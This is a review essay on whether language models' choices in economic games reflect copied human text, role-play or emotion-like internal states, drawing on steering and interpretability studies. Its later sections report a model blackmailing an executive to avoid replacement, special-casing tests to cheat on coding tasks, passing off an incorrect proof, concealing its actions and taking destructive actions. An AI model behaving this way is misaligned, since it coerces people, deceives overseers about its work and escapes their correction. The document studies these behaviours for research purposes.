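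A partner who received a promise from somebody else expects as much as one who received it from the decider, so the decider's guilt about disappointing the partner should be about equally strong in both cases. A dislike of breaking one's word should matter only when the decider made the promise. Vanberg's deciders treated partners better when the promise had been their own. Ismayilov reversed this setup by withholding the message, so the decider had made a promise but the partner could not be relying on it.

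For a model in a one-round game where breaking the promise pays, the explanations make these predictions:

| Situation | Guilt about letting the partner down | Dislike of breaking one's word | Payoff calculation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model made the promise to this partner | Keeps it | Keeps it | Breaks it |
| Another player made the promise to this partner | Acts as promised | Feels free to do otherwise | Does otherwise |
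| The model made a promise that never reached the partner | Feels free to break it | Keeps it | Breaks it |

None of the experiments on models described here switches partners in this way, but one that did would be easy to run. The model would write its own message in a game like Charness and Dufwenberg's, with no instruction to maximise its payout, and a second prompt would then tell it about the partner switch or the undelivered note.

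A model may keep its promise simply because the promise is in its prompt and acting as promised continues the text, a complication that doesn't arise with people. To check this, the experimenter could show the same sentence once as the model's message and once as another player's. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* already uses this kind of swap, attributing one player's message to the other and recording how the model's probability of each action changes, although it studies steadiness, not promises.

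The partner's view of the model matters too. Anwar and Georgalos cite work by Karpus and colleagues (2021) in which people felt less guilt about exploiting an AI than a person, and work by Bogliacino and colleagues (2023) in which people were less inclined to believe an individual promise written by an AI. A model that had learned the second pattern might expect people to put little trust in its promises. Guilt aversion would then predict that it breaks more promises to people who know they are dealing with a machine.

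After breaking a promise, people also show guilt by apologising to the person they wronged or compensating them. Shi and colleagues let their models reflect after every round, but prompted them only to assess the other players, and their published measures compare plans, announcements and actions, not the wording of later messages. A direct test would let a model break a promise and then give it money to divide between the partner it had harmed and an equally poor bystander. A model acting from guilt should give the partner more. If a random device had overruled the model and caused the same loss, that preference should shrink, whereas a general wish to help whoever has lost money would leave it unchanged.

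## Is the behaviour copied from human text?

A language model that refuses an offer of $2 out of $10 has almost certainly learned from papers about people who did the same, and from many stories about people who resent being cheated. The refusal could come from that text even if nothing in the model works like anger.

A language model could keep promises or punish unfairness in four main ways. It may recognise the game and give the answer reported in published papers. It may play a human character and do what the person in the prompt would probably do. It may follow a fairness rule learned in training, such as objecting to unequal shares. Or it may compute the payoffs and choose whatever serves the goal in the prompt.

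If something like an emotion causes the behaviour instead, worse treatment should produce a stronger reaction, the reaction should carry over to situations that no paper describes, and the model should sometimes give up payoffs it has been asked to pursue. The table shows what each explanation predicts when an experimenter changes the game.

| Explanation | The same game in disguise | Payoffs changed so that the usual human choice loses money | A different character or wording |
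|---|---|---|---|
| Repeating published results | The human pattern disappears | The usual choice persists | Little change |
| Playing a human character | The pattern survives | Choices adjust about as much as people's would | Choices follow the character |
| Following a fairness rule | The pattern survives if the unequal shares are visible | The usual choice persists | Little change |
| Computing payoffs | Choices follow the payoffs | Choices follow the new payoffs | No change |
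| An emotion-like state | The pattern survives | Some choices go against the payoffs, more often after worse treatment | Choices change if the provocation does |

Character play is the hardest explanation to tell apart from emotion, because a good imitation of an angry person would also react more strongly to worse treatment, carry over to new situations and give up money to punish. Both explanations can be true, since copying explains where a disposition came from and a functional emotion explains what produces the choice now. A model could have learned from human text to form an internal state that tracks provocation, and then act on that state.

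### Matching people's answers

If models copy human text, they should resemble people, so a resemblance isn't evidence for emotion over copying. The usual measures also don't establish a close resemblance. In Mei and colleagues' behavioural Turing test (final version 2024), a program draws one answer from a model and one from a person and checks which is more common among people. The model passes if its answer is at least as common in more than half of the draws. *LLMs4All* (2025), a review of language models in academic research, reports that GPT-4 came remarkably close to human distributions in this work, though it was more altruistic and cooperative than people.

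A model scores best on the test by always giving the most common human answer. Suppose 50 per cent of human responders would accept no less than $50 out of $100, 20 per cent no less than $25, and 30 per cent as little as $1. A model that always answers $50 never loses a comparison, while one that reproduces the human mixture exactly loses 31 per cent of them.

When Wang and colleagues repeated the games, GPT-4o passed the test in every one, yet it named $1 as its lowest acceptable offer in all 100 runs and gave away exactly $50 in every dictator game. The spread of answers, as a share of the range allowed, was 0.231 for people, 0.054 for GPT-4o and 0.030 for DeepSeek-V3. A small Llama model varied almost as much as people (0.218) but failed the test in two games, so a model's answers can vary about as much as people's without resembling them.

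GPT-4o's answer of $1 also depended on the question. In *Bias-Adjusted LLM Agents for Human-Like Decision-Making via Behavioral Economics*, Kitadai, Fukasawa and Nishino (2025) gave the same release of GPT-4o actual offers to accept or reject, instead of asking for its minimum. It accepted nearly anything above 20 coins out of 100. In Li and Shirado's experiment, GPT-4o asked for 10 per cent on average. By the inequity-aversion formula, α (the dislike of being behind) is about 0.01 for the $1 answer, up to 0.33 for the 20-coin cut-off and 0.125 for the 10 per cent average. A stable dislike of unfair offers should not vary thirtyfold with the form of the question.

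Differences from human behaviour don't settle the question either. Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, ran twelve small downloadable models through several games. In the public goods game, eight of the eleven models with enough data started with contributions close to people's, but none finished close to them. Seven models gave more at the end than at the start, and only one gave less, as people usually do. The option to punish lowered final contributions in four of the nine models that allowed the comparison, as it had in Teo's experiment.

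A model would behave this way if it had learned only the typical opening move from text, or if its training as a polite assistant kept it contributing regardless of what it registered about free riders. Not acting angrily also doesn't prove that nothing like anger was present, because people felt angrier but refused offers less often when refusing couldn't hurt the proposer.

### Looking for recall

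If a model repeats published results, it should be most accurate on famous studies that appeared before its training ended. Capraro, Di Paolo and Pizziol (2024), in *Assessing Large Language Models' ability to predict how humans balance self-interest*, gave GPT-4 the instructions of 108 dictator-game experiments and asked how 1,000 people in the relevant country would choose. Its accuracy was not significantly related to a study's citation count or to whether the study appeared before 2021, when the model's training data ended.

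In the 94 standard games, GPT-4 also overestimated average giving, predicting that people would give 42.4 per cent of the money when they gave 30.6 per cent. It correctly predicted clusters of people who give nothing, half or everything, but it expected 21.6 per cent of people to give everything, and only 8.5 per cent did. These errors are good evidence that GPT-4 wasn't recalling the results of individual studies. It could still have learned the general pattern from them, with an optimistic bias that Capraro and colleagues tentatively attribute to its training on human feedback.

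Disguising a game tests for recall more directly, but models may still recognise the game. *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory* (2026) rewrote the rules of tic-tac-toe so that the positions and moves looked different but the game was equivalent. Performance hardly changed, and the models' written reasoning showed that they often identified the game from the rules alone. The ultimatum game has even simpler rules, so a model that still refuses low offers under a new cover story may have recognised it. Recognition might not affect behaviour much, though. Bin Tareaf asked the twelve models whether they recognised each experiment, and their answers predicted none of their behaviour.

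Changing the payoffs avoids this difficulty, because even if a model recognises the game, its choices show whether it has noticed the new numbers. Bin Tareaf gave responders a fixed set of offers from 10 to 50 points out of 100, first under the normal rules and then in a version where refusing paid the responder 40. In the changed version, a responder who cares only about points should refuse anything below 40. The table shows how the change affected the models' cut-offs.

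| Effect of the 40-point payment on the cut-off | Number of models |
|---|---|
| Moved to where the payment puts it | 1 |
| Rose | 2 |
| Fell | 2 |
| Stayed the same | 3 |
| No clear cut-off in the changed game | 3 |
| Appeared for the first time, at the usual human level | 1 |

The one model that got it right, R1-Distill, is a small model trained on the output of a larger reasoning model. It refused offers of 10 to 37 more than 95 per cent of the time and accepted offers of 40 or more. Refusing 40 would have left its own payoff unchanged and, if the proposer still got nothing after a refusal, would have taken away the proposer's 60. Accepting 40 therefore fits payoff calculation better than resentment. Bin Tareaf treats the two models whose cut-offs rose as having fallen short, although one moved from 33 to 40, where accepting and refusing pay the same.

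Qwen3-32B is the clearest example of recall in any of these experiments. It had no cut-off under the normal rules. When refusing earned 40 points, it refused offers up to 30 but accepted 33 and 37, giving up 7 and 3 points. Its new cut-off was close to a third, the figure papers often give for human responders.

Inequity aversion can't explain this, again assuming that the proposer gets nothing after a refusal. Accepting 33 leaves the responder 34 points behind and is worth 33 − 34α. Refusing leaves the responder 40 points ahead and is worth 40 − 40β, where β is the dislike of being ahead. Fehr and Schmidt's model assumes that β is no greater than α and less than 1, so refusing is always better, by at least 7 − 6β.

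The same model, Qwen3-32B, also seemed to copy a familiar pattern of play in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Bin Tareaf changed the payoffs so that cooperating earned more whatever the partner did. The model cooperated in each of the first nine rounds but defected in 32 per cent of final rounds. People usually defect at the end of the ordinary game, but here defecting earned fewer points.

However, it is easy to mistake other behaviour for recall. In another game, pairs of agents had to settle on the same name from a list of ten. With five models, the agents agreed in every one of the first twenty meetings, and Bin Tareaf at first concluded that the models were retrieving the outcome of a known experiment. But the agents had all seen the names in the same order and picked the first. When each agent got its own shuffled list, the same models needed 75 to 129 meetings to settle on a name, where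 the minimum possible under the measure is 50, so the shared order explained much of their earlier agreement. All of this evidence comes from one researcher and from models small enough to run on a single home graphics card, so it is weak evidence of how often the largest models rely on recall.

### Characters and wording

The evidence for character play is stronger. Coletta, Dwarakanath and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-driven Imitation of Subrational Behavior*, used GPT-4 as a source of imperfect human decisions. They told it to impersonate either "a human called Jerry" or a Jerry who cares a lot about fairness, and collected ten answers for each possible offer out of $10. They trained a small responder program on the answers, and a proposer program learned by trial and error what to offer the responder.

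The proposer settled on keeping $8 and offering $2 to the ordinary Jerry, who refused less than 20 per cent. It settled on roughly equal shares with the fair Jerry, and kept almost everything when the responder was trained only to earn money. A few words about Jerry's values moved the responder from accepting a fifth to demanding about half.

Coletta and colleagues write that memorised training data isn't a limitation for their purpose, because it makes the simulated behaviour more faithful. That is reasonable for simulating people, but it means the study can't show why GPT-4 refuses. The fit to human results also depended on the prompt. They set the wait at two hours in their version of an experiment on whether children will wait for a second sweet. GPT-4 was more inclined to wait when the time was the original 15 minutes.

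Kitadai and colleagues used more detailed characters. Each prompt included one person's scores on 21 measures of attitudes, such as dislike of having less than others and willingness to punish, which economists had collected from 1,000 Americans. With these descriptions, GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted low offers less often, and their acceptance rates rose with the offer as people's do. The gap between GPT-4o's responses and the human ones shrank by about two-thirds.

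The prompt supplied each character's attitude to unfairness, which makes the improvement less surprising. The comparison without characters was also bound to differ from human behaviour. The researchers set the temperature to zero, so 1,000 responders with the same prompt were practically one responder repeated 1,000 times, which can't produce a gradual curve.

Giving a model a character can change which offers it refuses, even when the description doesn't mention fairness. Wang and colleagues gave four models an age, a sex, an education level, an ethnicity or an occupation. These descriptions significantly changed the lowest offer the models would accept in the ultimatum game in 52 per cent of comparisons, and their contributions to a public good in 12.5 per cent. In a separate set of budgeting tasks, the characters had no effect on how consistent the models' choices were. The models could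 keep to a consistent trade-off, but the prompt influenced which one they adopted. A model with its own tendency to reject unfair offers should be less sensitive to details such as an assigned occupation.

Wording can matter as much when no character is involved. *Same Game, Different Story* (2026) reanalysed four social dilemmas played by GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2. With the same payoffs, the models cooperated about 31 percentage points more often when the story was about friends sharing than when it was about business. Teo's experiment, in which renaming a sanction changed contributions, is a milder example. Huynh and colleagues found that the language of the prompt also has an effect. Models defected throughout the game most often in Arabic, followed by Vietnamese, and this order was similar for models from different companies. Shared patterns in the training text would explain that similarity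 better than one company's training methods.

If the models were only calculating payoffs, none of these changes should matter. Emotion could explain the difference between friends and business partners, since cheating a friend is a worse offence, but so could imitation. Neither can explain why, in another of Bin Tareaf's results, listing the same two actions in the opposite order lowered Qwen3-14B's cooperation by 58 percentage points and Llama 3.1's by 40. The order of a list gives no cause for emotion and isn't part of a character a model could imitate, so much of what these small models did was not a response to the game.

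Numbers in a prompt tend to have the opposite effect to friendly stories. *GT-HarmBench* (2026) found that adding explicit payoffs to realistic scenarios moved models towards self-interested choices. When the researchers removed the story and gave the models 490 bare prisoner's dilemmas, the vast majority of the models defected. The models may have worked this out from the payoffs, or they may have repeated the textbook answer, which is also to defect. These explanations can be separated only with payoffs that make the textbook answer wrong, as in Bin Tareaf's changed versions.

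### Before and after instruction training

A language model starts as a base model, trained only to continue text. Developers then train it on examples of good answers, and usually train it further towards answers that people or a scoring program prefer. The base model should already follow a fairness rule if the rule is copied from human text, and lack it if the rule comes from this later training.

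In *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026) compared how well 120 base models and their trained versions predicted 10,050 real human decisions. For each decision, they measured the probability the model gave to a next word such as "accept" or "reject", and checked how well this tracked what people had chosen. In games with several rounds, including bargaining, the base model predicted better in 213 of 235 comparisons. The trained versions did better on games played once, by about four to one, and their predictions there were closer to the choices game theory recommends.

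People retaliate and repay kindness mostly in games with several rounds, which is where the base models did best. The models evidently learned how people retaliate from the text they were first trained on, and later training shifts their predictions towards conduct that people approve of. This suggests that their emotional-looking behaviour is copied from human text, although a model that can predict retaliation won't necessarily retaliate when it plays.

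In *Coopshift*, Liu, Du and colleagues (2026) tested seven families of small models in the same games, using the base version, the version trained on example answers and the version with further preference training. Copies of each model played one another for 200 rounds. The table shows contributions in the public goods game when players could see the last 40 rounds, and how much cooperation changed across six games when players saw 40 past rounds instead of two.

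| Version | Contributed when each unit returned 0.8 | Contributed when each unit returned 0.4 | Effect of a longer history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 60% | 57% | −1 point |
| Trained on examples | 43% | 34% | −8 points |
| Further preference training | 42% | 31% | −11 points |

Instruction training made the models less cooperative and more responsive to both payoffs and history. This is evidence against the idea, which several researchers have suggested for games played once, that the models' generosity is simply a habit learned in training as an assistant. *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly found that Llama 3 8B leaned towards cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma less strongly after instruction training than before it. But a base model that contributes about 60 per cent whatever the payoffs may be largely ignoring the game,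 so its cooperation isn't necessarily generosity.

Preference training did make models more generous in single decisions. In the public goods game, models with this training contributed about 9 percentage points more often than those trained only on examples when they decided once, but about 1 point less often in repeated play. The effect may not last once a model has seen a long record of other players' choices.

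An emotion-like state would make a model react to how it was treated in the past. In repeated play, a calculating player would also react, because partners who defected before will probably defect again. To separate these explanations, Liu, Du and colleagues gave the models records of earlier games and told some of them that the current round was the last. Keeping one's money always earns more in a final round, so the records should make no difference to a player who only calculates payoffs.

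The models contributed less often when they could see the records. Models trained on examples contributed in about 52 per cent of final-round decisions with the records hidden and 36 per cent with them visible. For models with preference training, the figures were about 47 and 35 per cent. The drop fits people's habit of giving less to those who gave little, and it is the best evidence here against payoff calculation as the whole explanation. However, the effect varied enormously between the seven families. The comparison also averages over records of good and bad treatment, so it doesn't show whether worse treatment produced a larger cut, which would suggest something like resentment.

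### Which explanation fits which finding

Payoff calculation best fits the behaviour of GPT-5 mini, which would accept almost any offer and ignored its own announcements when told to maximise its payout. It also fits R1-Distill's refusals.

Some observers punished almost any unequal split, which fits a fairness rule, but their instructions had hinted at that rule. The smaller Llama had no such hint when it told people to hold out for half at every stake, and it could have learned this from training or from common advice about fairness.

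Character play explains the human-like rejection curves that appear once a prompt describes a person. It probably also explains much of the outrage that observers reported in the third-party punishment game, because their prompts stated how emotionally reactive they were. Direct recall of published results has the least support, and Qwen3-32B's cut-off near a third is the only finding here that we need recall to explain.

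Some findings fit neither calculation nor a fixed rule. GPT-4 forgave a defection that might have been a mistake, and Kumar and colleagues' retrained models sent far more money to a random device than to a person with the same poor record. In both cases, the models' behaviour depended on whether someone was to blame, as people's anger does.

A model that faithfully copied a resentful person would also punish deliberate unfairness but not accidents or chance outcomes, because people react that way. A more elaborate game can't distinguish this copy from a model with a state that works like resentment, because both would make the same choices. They could differ in what happens between the provocation and the choice, and finding out whether they do requires measuring and altering the model's internal activations.

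## Do emotion-like states inside the models drive what they do?

To test whether an emotion affects people's choices, psychologists often induce it, for instance with upsetting pictures, and then present an unrelated decision. Researchers can do something similar to a language model by describing the emotion in the prompt or by altering the model's activations, the numbers it computes for each piece of text as it predicts the next. Describing the emotion mostly tests what the model has learned about emotional people, while altering the activations can show whether something between the provocation and the choice works like an emotion.

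### Telling a model that it is sad

Prompting is the simpler method. Mozikov and colleagues (2024) used it in *EAI*, a study of emotional decision-making in strategic games and ethical dilemmas. Another experiment, cited by Liu and colleagues, prompted models to imagine a snake before making an investment. In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) compared prompting with altering activations in the same downloadable models, from the Qwen3, Llama 3.1 and Olmo 3 families. Their prompts told a model to pretend to feel an emotion and usually included examples of emotional text. To alter the activations, they added a pattern derived from a public collection of texts labelled by emotion.

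In one of Tak and colleagues' tasks, the ultimatum game, the model was the responder and received all 47 whole-dollar offers below half for sums from $5 to $15. Sadness and disgust led most of the models to reject more of these offers, as earlier studies had found in people. The main exception was the version of Olmo 3 that answers without reasoning first. Tak and colleagues warn that the models may match people simply because the ultimatum game has been studied so often that summaries of how emotions affect it probably appear in the training data.

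The test also included only unfair offers, so a model would get the same score whether it became more sensitive to unfairness or more likely to refuse any offer. Emotional steering made the models' choices slightly less coherent in a separate test of rational choice, and the effect grew with steering strength. If a model normally takes the money, some of its extra refusals could therefore be mistakes.

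The two methods affected the models' reasoning differently. Tak and colleagues quote Qwen3-8B's reasoning when it had to choose between $105 tomorrow and $100 today. With a prompt about fear, it first wrote that the user wanted it to pretend to be a frightened human, then tried to work out what such a person would choose. With fear added to its activations, it wrote that it was shaking and lost track of whether it was supposed to name the better option or the worse one.

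Their gambling tasks show the same contrast. When the prompt described fear, the smaller Qwen3-4B almost never gambled, however good the odds. When the researchers altered its activations instead, it became more cautious but still gambled more often as the expected payoff rose, which is closer to how frightened people behave. A described emotion therefore works much like an assigned character. The model infers what such a person would do and often exaggerates it.

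Tak and colleagues tested anger in several tasks but not in the ultimatum game, although anger is the emotion with the best evidence for driving people to reject offers. In short legal cases, models with anger added to their activations tended to recommend harsher punishment when they reasoned before answering. Without reasoning, the effect shrank, vanished or reversed in some models. The models gave up nothing to recommend a punishment, so this wasn't costly punishment.

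In a task about public assistance for people in hardship, angry people recommend less help and sad people recommend more. When researchers altered Qwen3-4B's activations using a pattern for either emotion, the model recommended more help. The researchers suggest that their anger pattern may mix anger at a person with moral outrage. A pattern labelled "anger" may therefore not reproduce much of what anger does in people.

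### Finding an emotion in the activations

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, looked for representations of emotion concepts inside Claude Sonnet 4.5. They could record and change the model's activations because they work at Anthropic, which makes Claude. They started from 171 emotion words, including several that matter in economic games, such as angry, resentful, vengeful, guilty, remorseful and grateful. For each word, they built an emotion vector, a direction in the activations that tracks the emotion concept.

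1. They had Claude write short stories about a character who feels the emotion, with 12 stories on each of 100 topics. For all 171 words, that makes about 205,000 stories. The instructions forbade the emotion word and its direct synonyms, so the stories had to convey the feeling through actions, bodily sensations, dialogue and circumstances.
2. They fed the stories back through the model and recorded its activations. For most of the analysis they used a layer (one of the successive stages of the computation) about two-thirds of the way through. They averaged over each story from the fiftieth token, or piece of text, onwards, by which point the emotion should be apparent.
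3. They averaged the activations over all the stories for one emotion and subtracted the average over all emotions.
4. They removed the patterns that vary most in emotionally neutral conversations, since these probably reflect something other than emotion.

Written as a formula, step 3 for anger is

v = (average over angry stories) − (average over all emotions)

The subtraction removes whatever all the stories have in common, such as being fiction and having a troubled main character, so what remains should distinguish anger from other emotions. The researchers read the vector by measuring how far the activations at some point in a text lie in its direction.

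To steer the model, they add the vector to its activations while it runs:

h′ = h + s · N · v / |v|

Here h is the original activation, N is the typical length of the activations at that layer, and s is the strength. With s at 0.05, the added vector is a twentieth as long as a typical activation. A negative s steers the model away from the emotion.

The vectors also became active on texts that fit their emotions but that the researchers hadn't used to build them. The "angry" vector became active when a user complained that a coworker had taken credit for their project, and the "guilty" vector became active when a user had forgotten their mother's birthday, though neither message named the emotion.

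A further check changed only one number in the text, a user's reported dose of a painkiller. As the dose rose from safe to life-threatening, the "afraid" vector became more active and the "calm" vector less so. The vectors evidently respond to what a number means as well as to emotional words. The same check could be applied to an ultimatum game by lowering the offer from $5 to $1 and measuring the "angry" vector just before the model answers.

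### What steering changes

Sofroniew and colleagues first tested the vectors on preferences. They had the model choose between pairs drawn from 64 activities and converted its choices into chess-style ratings. Adding the "blissful" vector while the model read about an activity raised that activity's rating by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered it by 303. On the usual chess scale, an activity that had won half its comparisons would then win about 77 per cent with "blissful" and 15 per cent with "hostile". The steering strength was 0.5, ten times that used in the table below.

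They then steered the model in two tests of bad behaviour. In the first, the model plays Alex, an email assistant at a fictional company. It learns from emails that another AI system will replace it and that Kyle, the executive in charge, is having an affair. In the second, the model has to write a program that sums a list of numbers faster than honest code can. A shortcut that works only on lists like those in the program's tests would pass. The table shows how often the model blackmailed Kyle or took the shortcut.

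| Steering | Blackmail | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 30% |
| Towards "desperate" | 72% | 100% |
| Away from "calm" | 66% | 100% |
| Away from "desperate" | 0% | 0% |
| Towards "calm" | 0% | 0% |

Across seven programming tasks of this kind, the model cheated about 5 per cent of the time when steered away from "desperate" at a strength of 0.1, and about 70 per cent of the time when steered towards it at the same strength. This is much better evidence that an internal state affects choices than the emotion ratings in the third-party punishment game, because the researchers changed the state without changing the prompt. The blackmail result comes from an early, unreleased version of the model, because the released version usually recognised that the scenario was a test.

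Steering the model towards "desperate" made it cheat more, but its writing stayed composed and methodical. Steering it away from "calm" produced capital letters, interrupted sentences and open talk of cheating. Earlier experiments gave reasons to doubt that a model's emotional words reveal what caused its choice, and the "desperate" result means that calm words don't rule out an emotion-like cause.

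### Anger, guilt and the games nobody ran

Steering the model towards "angry" raised the blackmail rate up to a strength of about 0.025, after which the rate fell. At 0.1, the model became so enraged in its writing that it told the whole company about Kyle's affair. Blackmail might have saved Alex, but exposing the affair gave up that leverage and gained nothing. This resembles a responder who gives up money to hurt an unfair proposer, and it is the closest these experiments come to costly punishment. But it happened under strong steering, in a story with an obvious villain.

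Without steering, the "angry" vector seems to respond to wrongs done to others. In one conversation, a user asked for ways to keep young, lower-income players spending in a game with gambling-like features. The vector was active while the model reasoned about how this would harm the players and weakened when the model refused. In another conversation, the vector was active as the model refused to help design features intended to addict children. When users criticised the model itself, the model tended to prepare a calm reply.

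GPT-4o and o1 behaved somewhat like this in Li and Shirado's games, where they punished readily on a stranger's behalf but rarely on their own behalf. The similarity is suggestive at most, because these are different models from a different company and Sofroniew and colleagues chose the gambling conversation from those where the vector was most active. That conversation therefore doesn't show how often the pattern occurs.

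The researchers found that "spiteful" and "obstinate" states were less active in the finished Claude than in its base model, while "brooding", "gloomy" and "reflective" states were more active. If spite contributes to rejecting unfair offers, training a model as an assistant would probably make it more willing to accept them. That would fit the very low minimum offers that some recent assistants accept, though nobody has connected the two by experiment.

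There is much less to report about guilt. The "guilty" vector raised the probability of words such as "conscience" and "shame", and it responded to the forgotten birthday. Sofroniew and colleagues describe steering results for desperation, calm, anger, nervousness and a few other emotions, but not for guilt. Their three case studies cover blackmail, cheating on programming tasks and flattering users, not economic games.

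The same technique could fill both gaps. In the ultimatum game, a researcher could subtract the "angry" vector and see whether the model accepts low offers that it previously refused. Subtracting random vectors of equal length would show whether any disturbance has this effect, and including equal splits would show whether the model had just become more agreeable. In a promise game, the researcher could measure how active the "guilty" vector is as the model chooses whether to keep its word, both when the promise has reached the partner and when it hasn't. This would add an internal measurement to the missing test for guilt.

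### A reaction to the text at hand

The emotion vectors that Sofroniew and colleagues found track whichever emotion matters for the words that come next. They represent the user's emotion while the model reads the user's message, the assistant's emotion while it replies, and a character's emotion when the assistant tells a story. This is more momentary than the lasting state people usually mean when they say that someone is angry.

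Earlier context can affect how the model represents emotion later in a conversation. In one comparison, a user wrote that their marriage had been going really well or really badly, then described an anniversary party in identical words. The model's later layers kept a difference in the "happy" vector throughout the description. This difference was small for most of the description but pronounced just before the reply.

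The researchers also looked directly for a lasting mood. They wrote dialogues in which a character had an emotion but might express it, hide it or talk about something unrelated, and trained a classifier to identify the emotion from the model's activations. It picked the right one of 15 emotions in 39 to 83 per cent of cases, depending on the type of dialogue, compared with 7 per cent for random guessing. But on ordinary documents it responded weakly, and mostly to passages with little emotional content. They concluded that it had probably learned quirks of the dialogues. A lasting state might still exist in a form they couldn't detect.

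A model can behave consistently without a lasting mood because at every step it can look back over the whole text so far. In a repeated game, a person's anger at a defection cools over time, but a model would have to rebuild its anger each round from the record in its prompt, where a defection in round 1 is as easy to read in round 9 as in round 2. So even if a model has a state that works like anger, that state may not fade on its own, and a slow return to cooperation would need some other cause, such as the partner's good behaviour since.

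The model uses the same emotion vectors for itself, the user and invented characters, and it has a separate set of directions for the emotions of whoever isn't speaking. These other-speaker directions also seem to partly represent how the speaker might react to the other person's feelings. Guilt aversion requires a player to estimate how disappointed someone else will be, so the model appears to represent at least part of what guilt aversion needs.

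### Emotions or situations

The stories that produced the vectors couldn't name the emotion, so much of what set the angry ones apart was the kind of thing that happens to angry people. An angry character has usually been wronged, just as a desperate one is usually running out of options. The anger vector might therefore represent a situation, "someone has wronged this character", as much as a feeling.

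The central objection in Peiris's *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* (2026) is that emotion vectors are only a stand-in for the representations that drive a model's behavior. On this account, models represent features of their circumstances, such as how constrained they are, whether anyone is watching and whether an action can be undone, and continue the text in a way that suits those circumstances. People describe such circumstances in emotional language, so emotion vectors pick up part of the representation, and steering with them changes what the model does.

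Peiris draws the evidence mainly from Anthropic's report on a later model, Claude Mythos Preview. Vectors for positive emotions made the model take destructive actions more often during its tasks, and vectors for negative emotions made it take them less often. Vectors for character traits also affected these actions, including one for being a perfectionist, which isn't an emotion. If paranoia and perfectionism both make a model stop and think, they may have caution in common.

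In another task, the model tried to prove something unprovable. Activation of the "desperate" vector rose during its honest attempts and fell when it settled on a trick. Activation of the hope and satisfaction vectors then rose as it presented an incorrect proof. Peiris finds the rise in satisfaction anomalous, since the model had achieved nothing, and concludes that the vectors follow the change from being stuck to having a way forward.

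These points aren't equally strong. People also feel satisfied when they wrongly believe they have finished a proof, so satisfaction with an incorrect proof is compatible with an emotion-like state. Peiris also argues that if desperation caused the cheating, the steered model should have sounded desperate, but people often act on emotions they don't display. In discussing the safety implications, Peiris writes that steering towards desperation changed the tone of the output but not the outcome. Sofroniew and colleagues found that it greatly increased cheating and left the tone unchanged.

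The perfectionism result is harder to answer. It suggests that something broader than any one emotion may be changing behaviour, which would also explain why different vectors often have similar effects.

Steering results also need to be checked against random changes of the same size. In *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, Khan, Ather and colleagues (2026) removed eight emotion directions from the activations of two small Qwen 2.5 models while the models classified texts as positive or negative. They compared this with removing random directions, adjusted to change the activations by the same amount. On tweets, removing the emotion directions lowered accuracy by 2.4 percentage points more than the random removal in the smaller model and 1.1 points more in the larger one. On sentences from film reviews, the extra loss was about 0.6 points in each model. None of these differences remained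 significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

In some tasks, any interference of the same size could produce most of the effects of interfering with a model's emotion directions. Khan and colleagues say that even their positive results don't establish a uniquely emotional mechanism. But random interference can't easily explain Sofroniew and colleagues' results, because pushing along one vector in opposite directions had opposite effects on blackmail and cheating.

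Peiris proposes applying emotion vectors and a sparse autoencoder to the same episodes to test whether emotions or situations drive the behaviour. A sparse autoencoder breaks activations into many separate features without being told which to look for. For some episodes in which Mythos Preview hid what it had done, Anthropic reported only sparse autoencoder results, which included features for concealment and for avoiding suspicion. If the emotion vectors stayed flat in those episodes while the concealment features were strongly active, something other than the emotions would be causing the behaviour. Peiris also suggests checking whether features for cheating become active before the "desperate" vector rises, in which case desperation would probably be a by-product.

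The timing check is the more informative of the two. A flat reading would show that concealment can happen without a detectable emotion, but desperation could still cause cheating elsewhere. Peiris also writes that functional emotions should persist from the model's rule-breaking into its concealment, but the states that Sofroniew and colleagues describe are momentary, so they needn't persist.

Within an economic game, anger at an unfair offer is hard to tell apart from a representation of the offer as unfair. People get angry at an offer when they see it as unfair and as somebody's fault, and both are features of the situation. A model with an internal state for "this player chose to cheat me", which made it refuse offers, would have much of what anger contributes to the game. But anger tends to spill over onto people who had nothing to do with it, whereas a representation of one proposer's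 unfairness should not affect how the model treats others. An experimenter could test for this by having a user insult the model in an unrelated exchange, then presenting an offer from somebody else and checking whether the model rejects it more often than it would have without the insult.

### Why a copied state can still be an emotion in function

The vectors almost certainly come from human text. Sofroniew and colleagues found that the vectors were largely the same in the base model and the finished assistant. They argue that a model learns to represent emotions because it has to predict what people will write, and an angry customer, for example, writes a different letter from a satisfied one.

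The vectors could affect a model's choices even though they come from human text. A model could learn to copy people's refusals by linking low offers directly to the word "reject". Or it could learn that low offers make people angry and that angry people refuse, and use a representation of anger when it refuses. Both are imitation, but only in the second case would removing the representation change the choice, and only then would the representation also affect how the model writes to the proposer or treats the next player.

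Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a summary for general readers, compares the model to a method actor, who gets inside a character's head and whose beliefs about what the character feels affect the performance. A developer can't specify what an assistant should do in every situation, so the model fills the gaps with what it has learned about how people react. When the assistant has to accept or reject an offer, the character's anger helps produce the decision.

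Unlike the model, an actor is known to have feelings of his own, which the role may or may not stir. Sofroniew and colleagues found no separate set of emotions belonging to the model behind its characters, though they can't rule one out. They don't claim that the model feels anything. The functional emotions they describe have no bodily component, such as a racing heart, and don't appear to outlast the text that evokes them. Whether they still count as emotions depends on what the word is used for. To explain a refusal, the state only has to respond to unfairness and make refusing more likely.

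This account could still fail for a particular game. If subtracting the "angry" vector left a model's refusals unchanged, the model would be copying them without any emotion-like step. Qwen3-32B would be a good model to test first because its cut-off near a third looked like recall.
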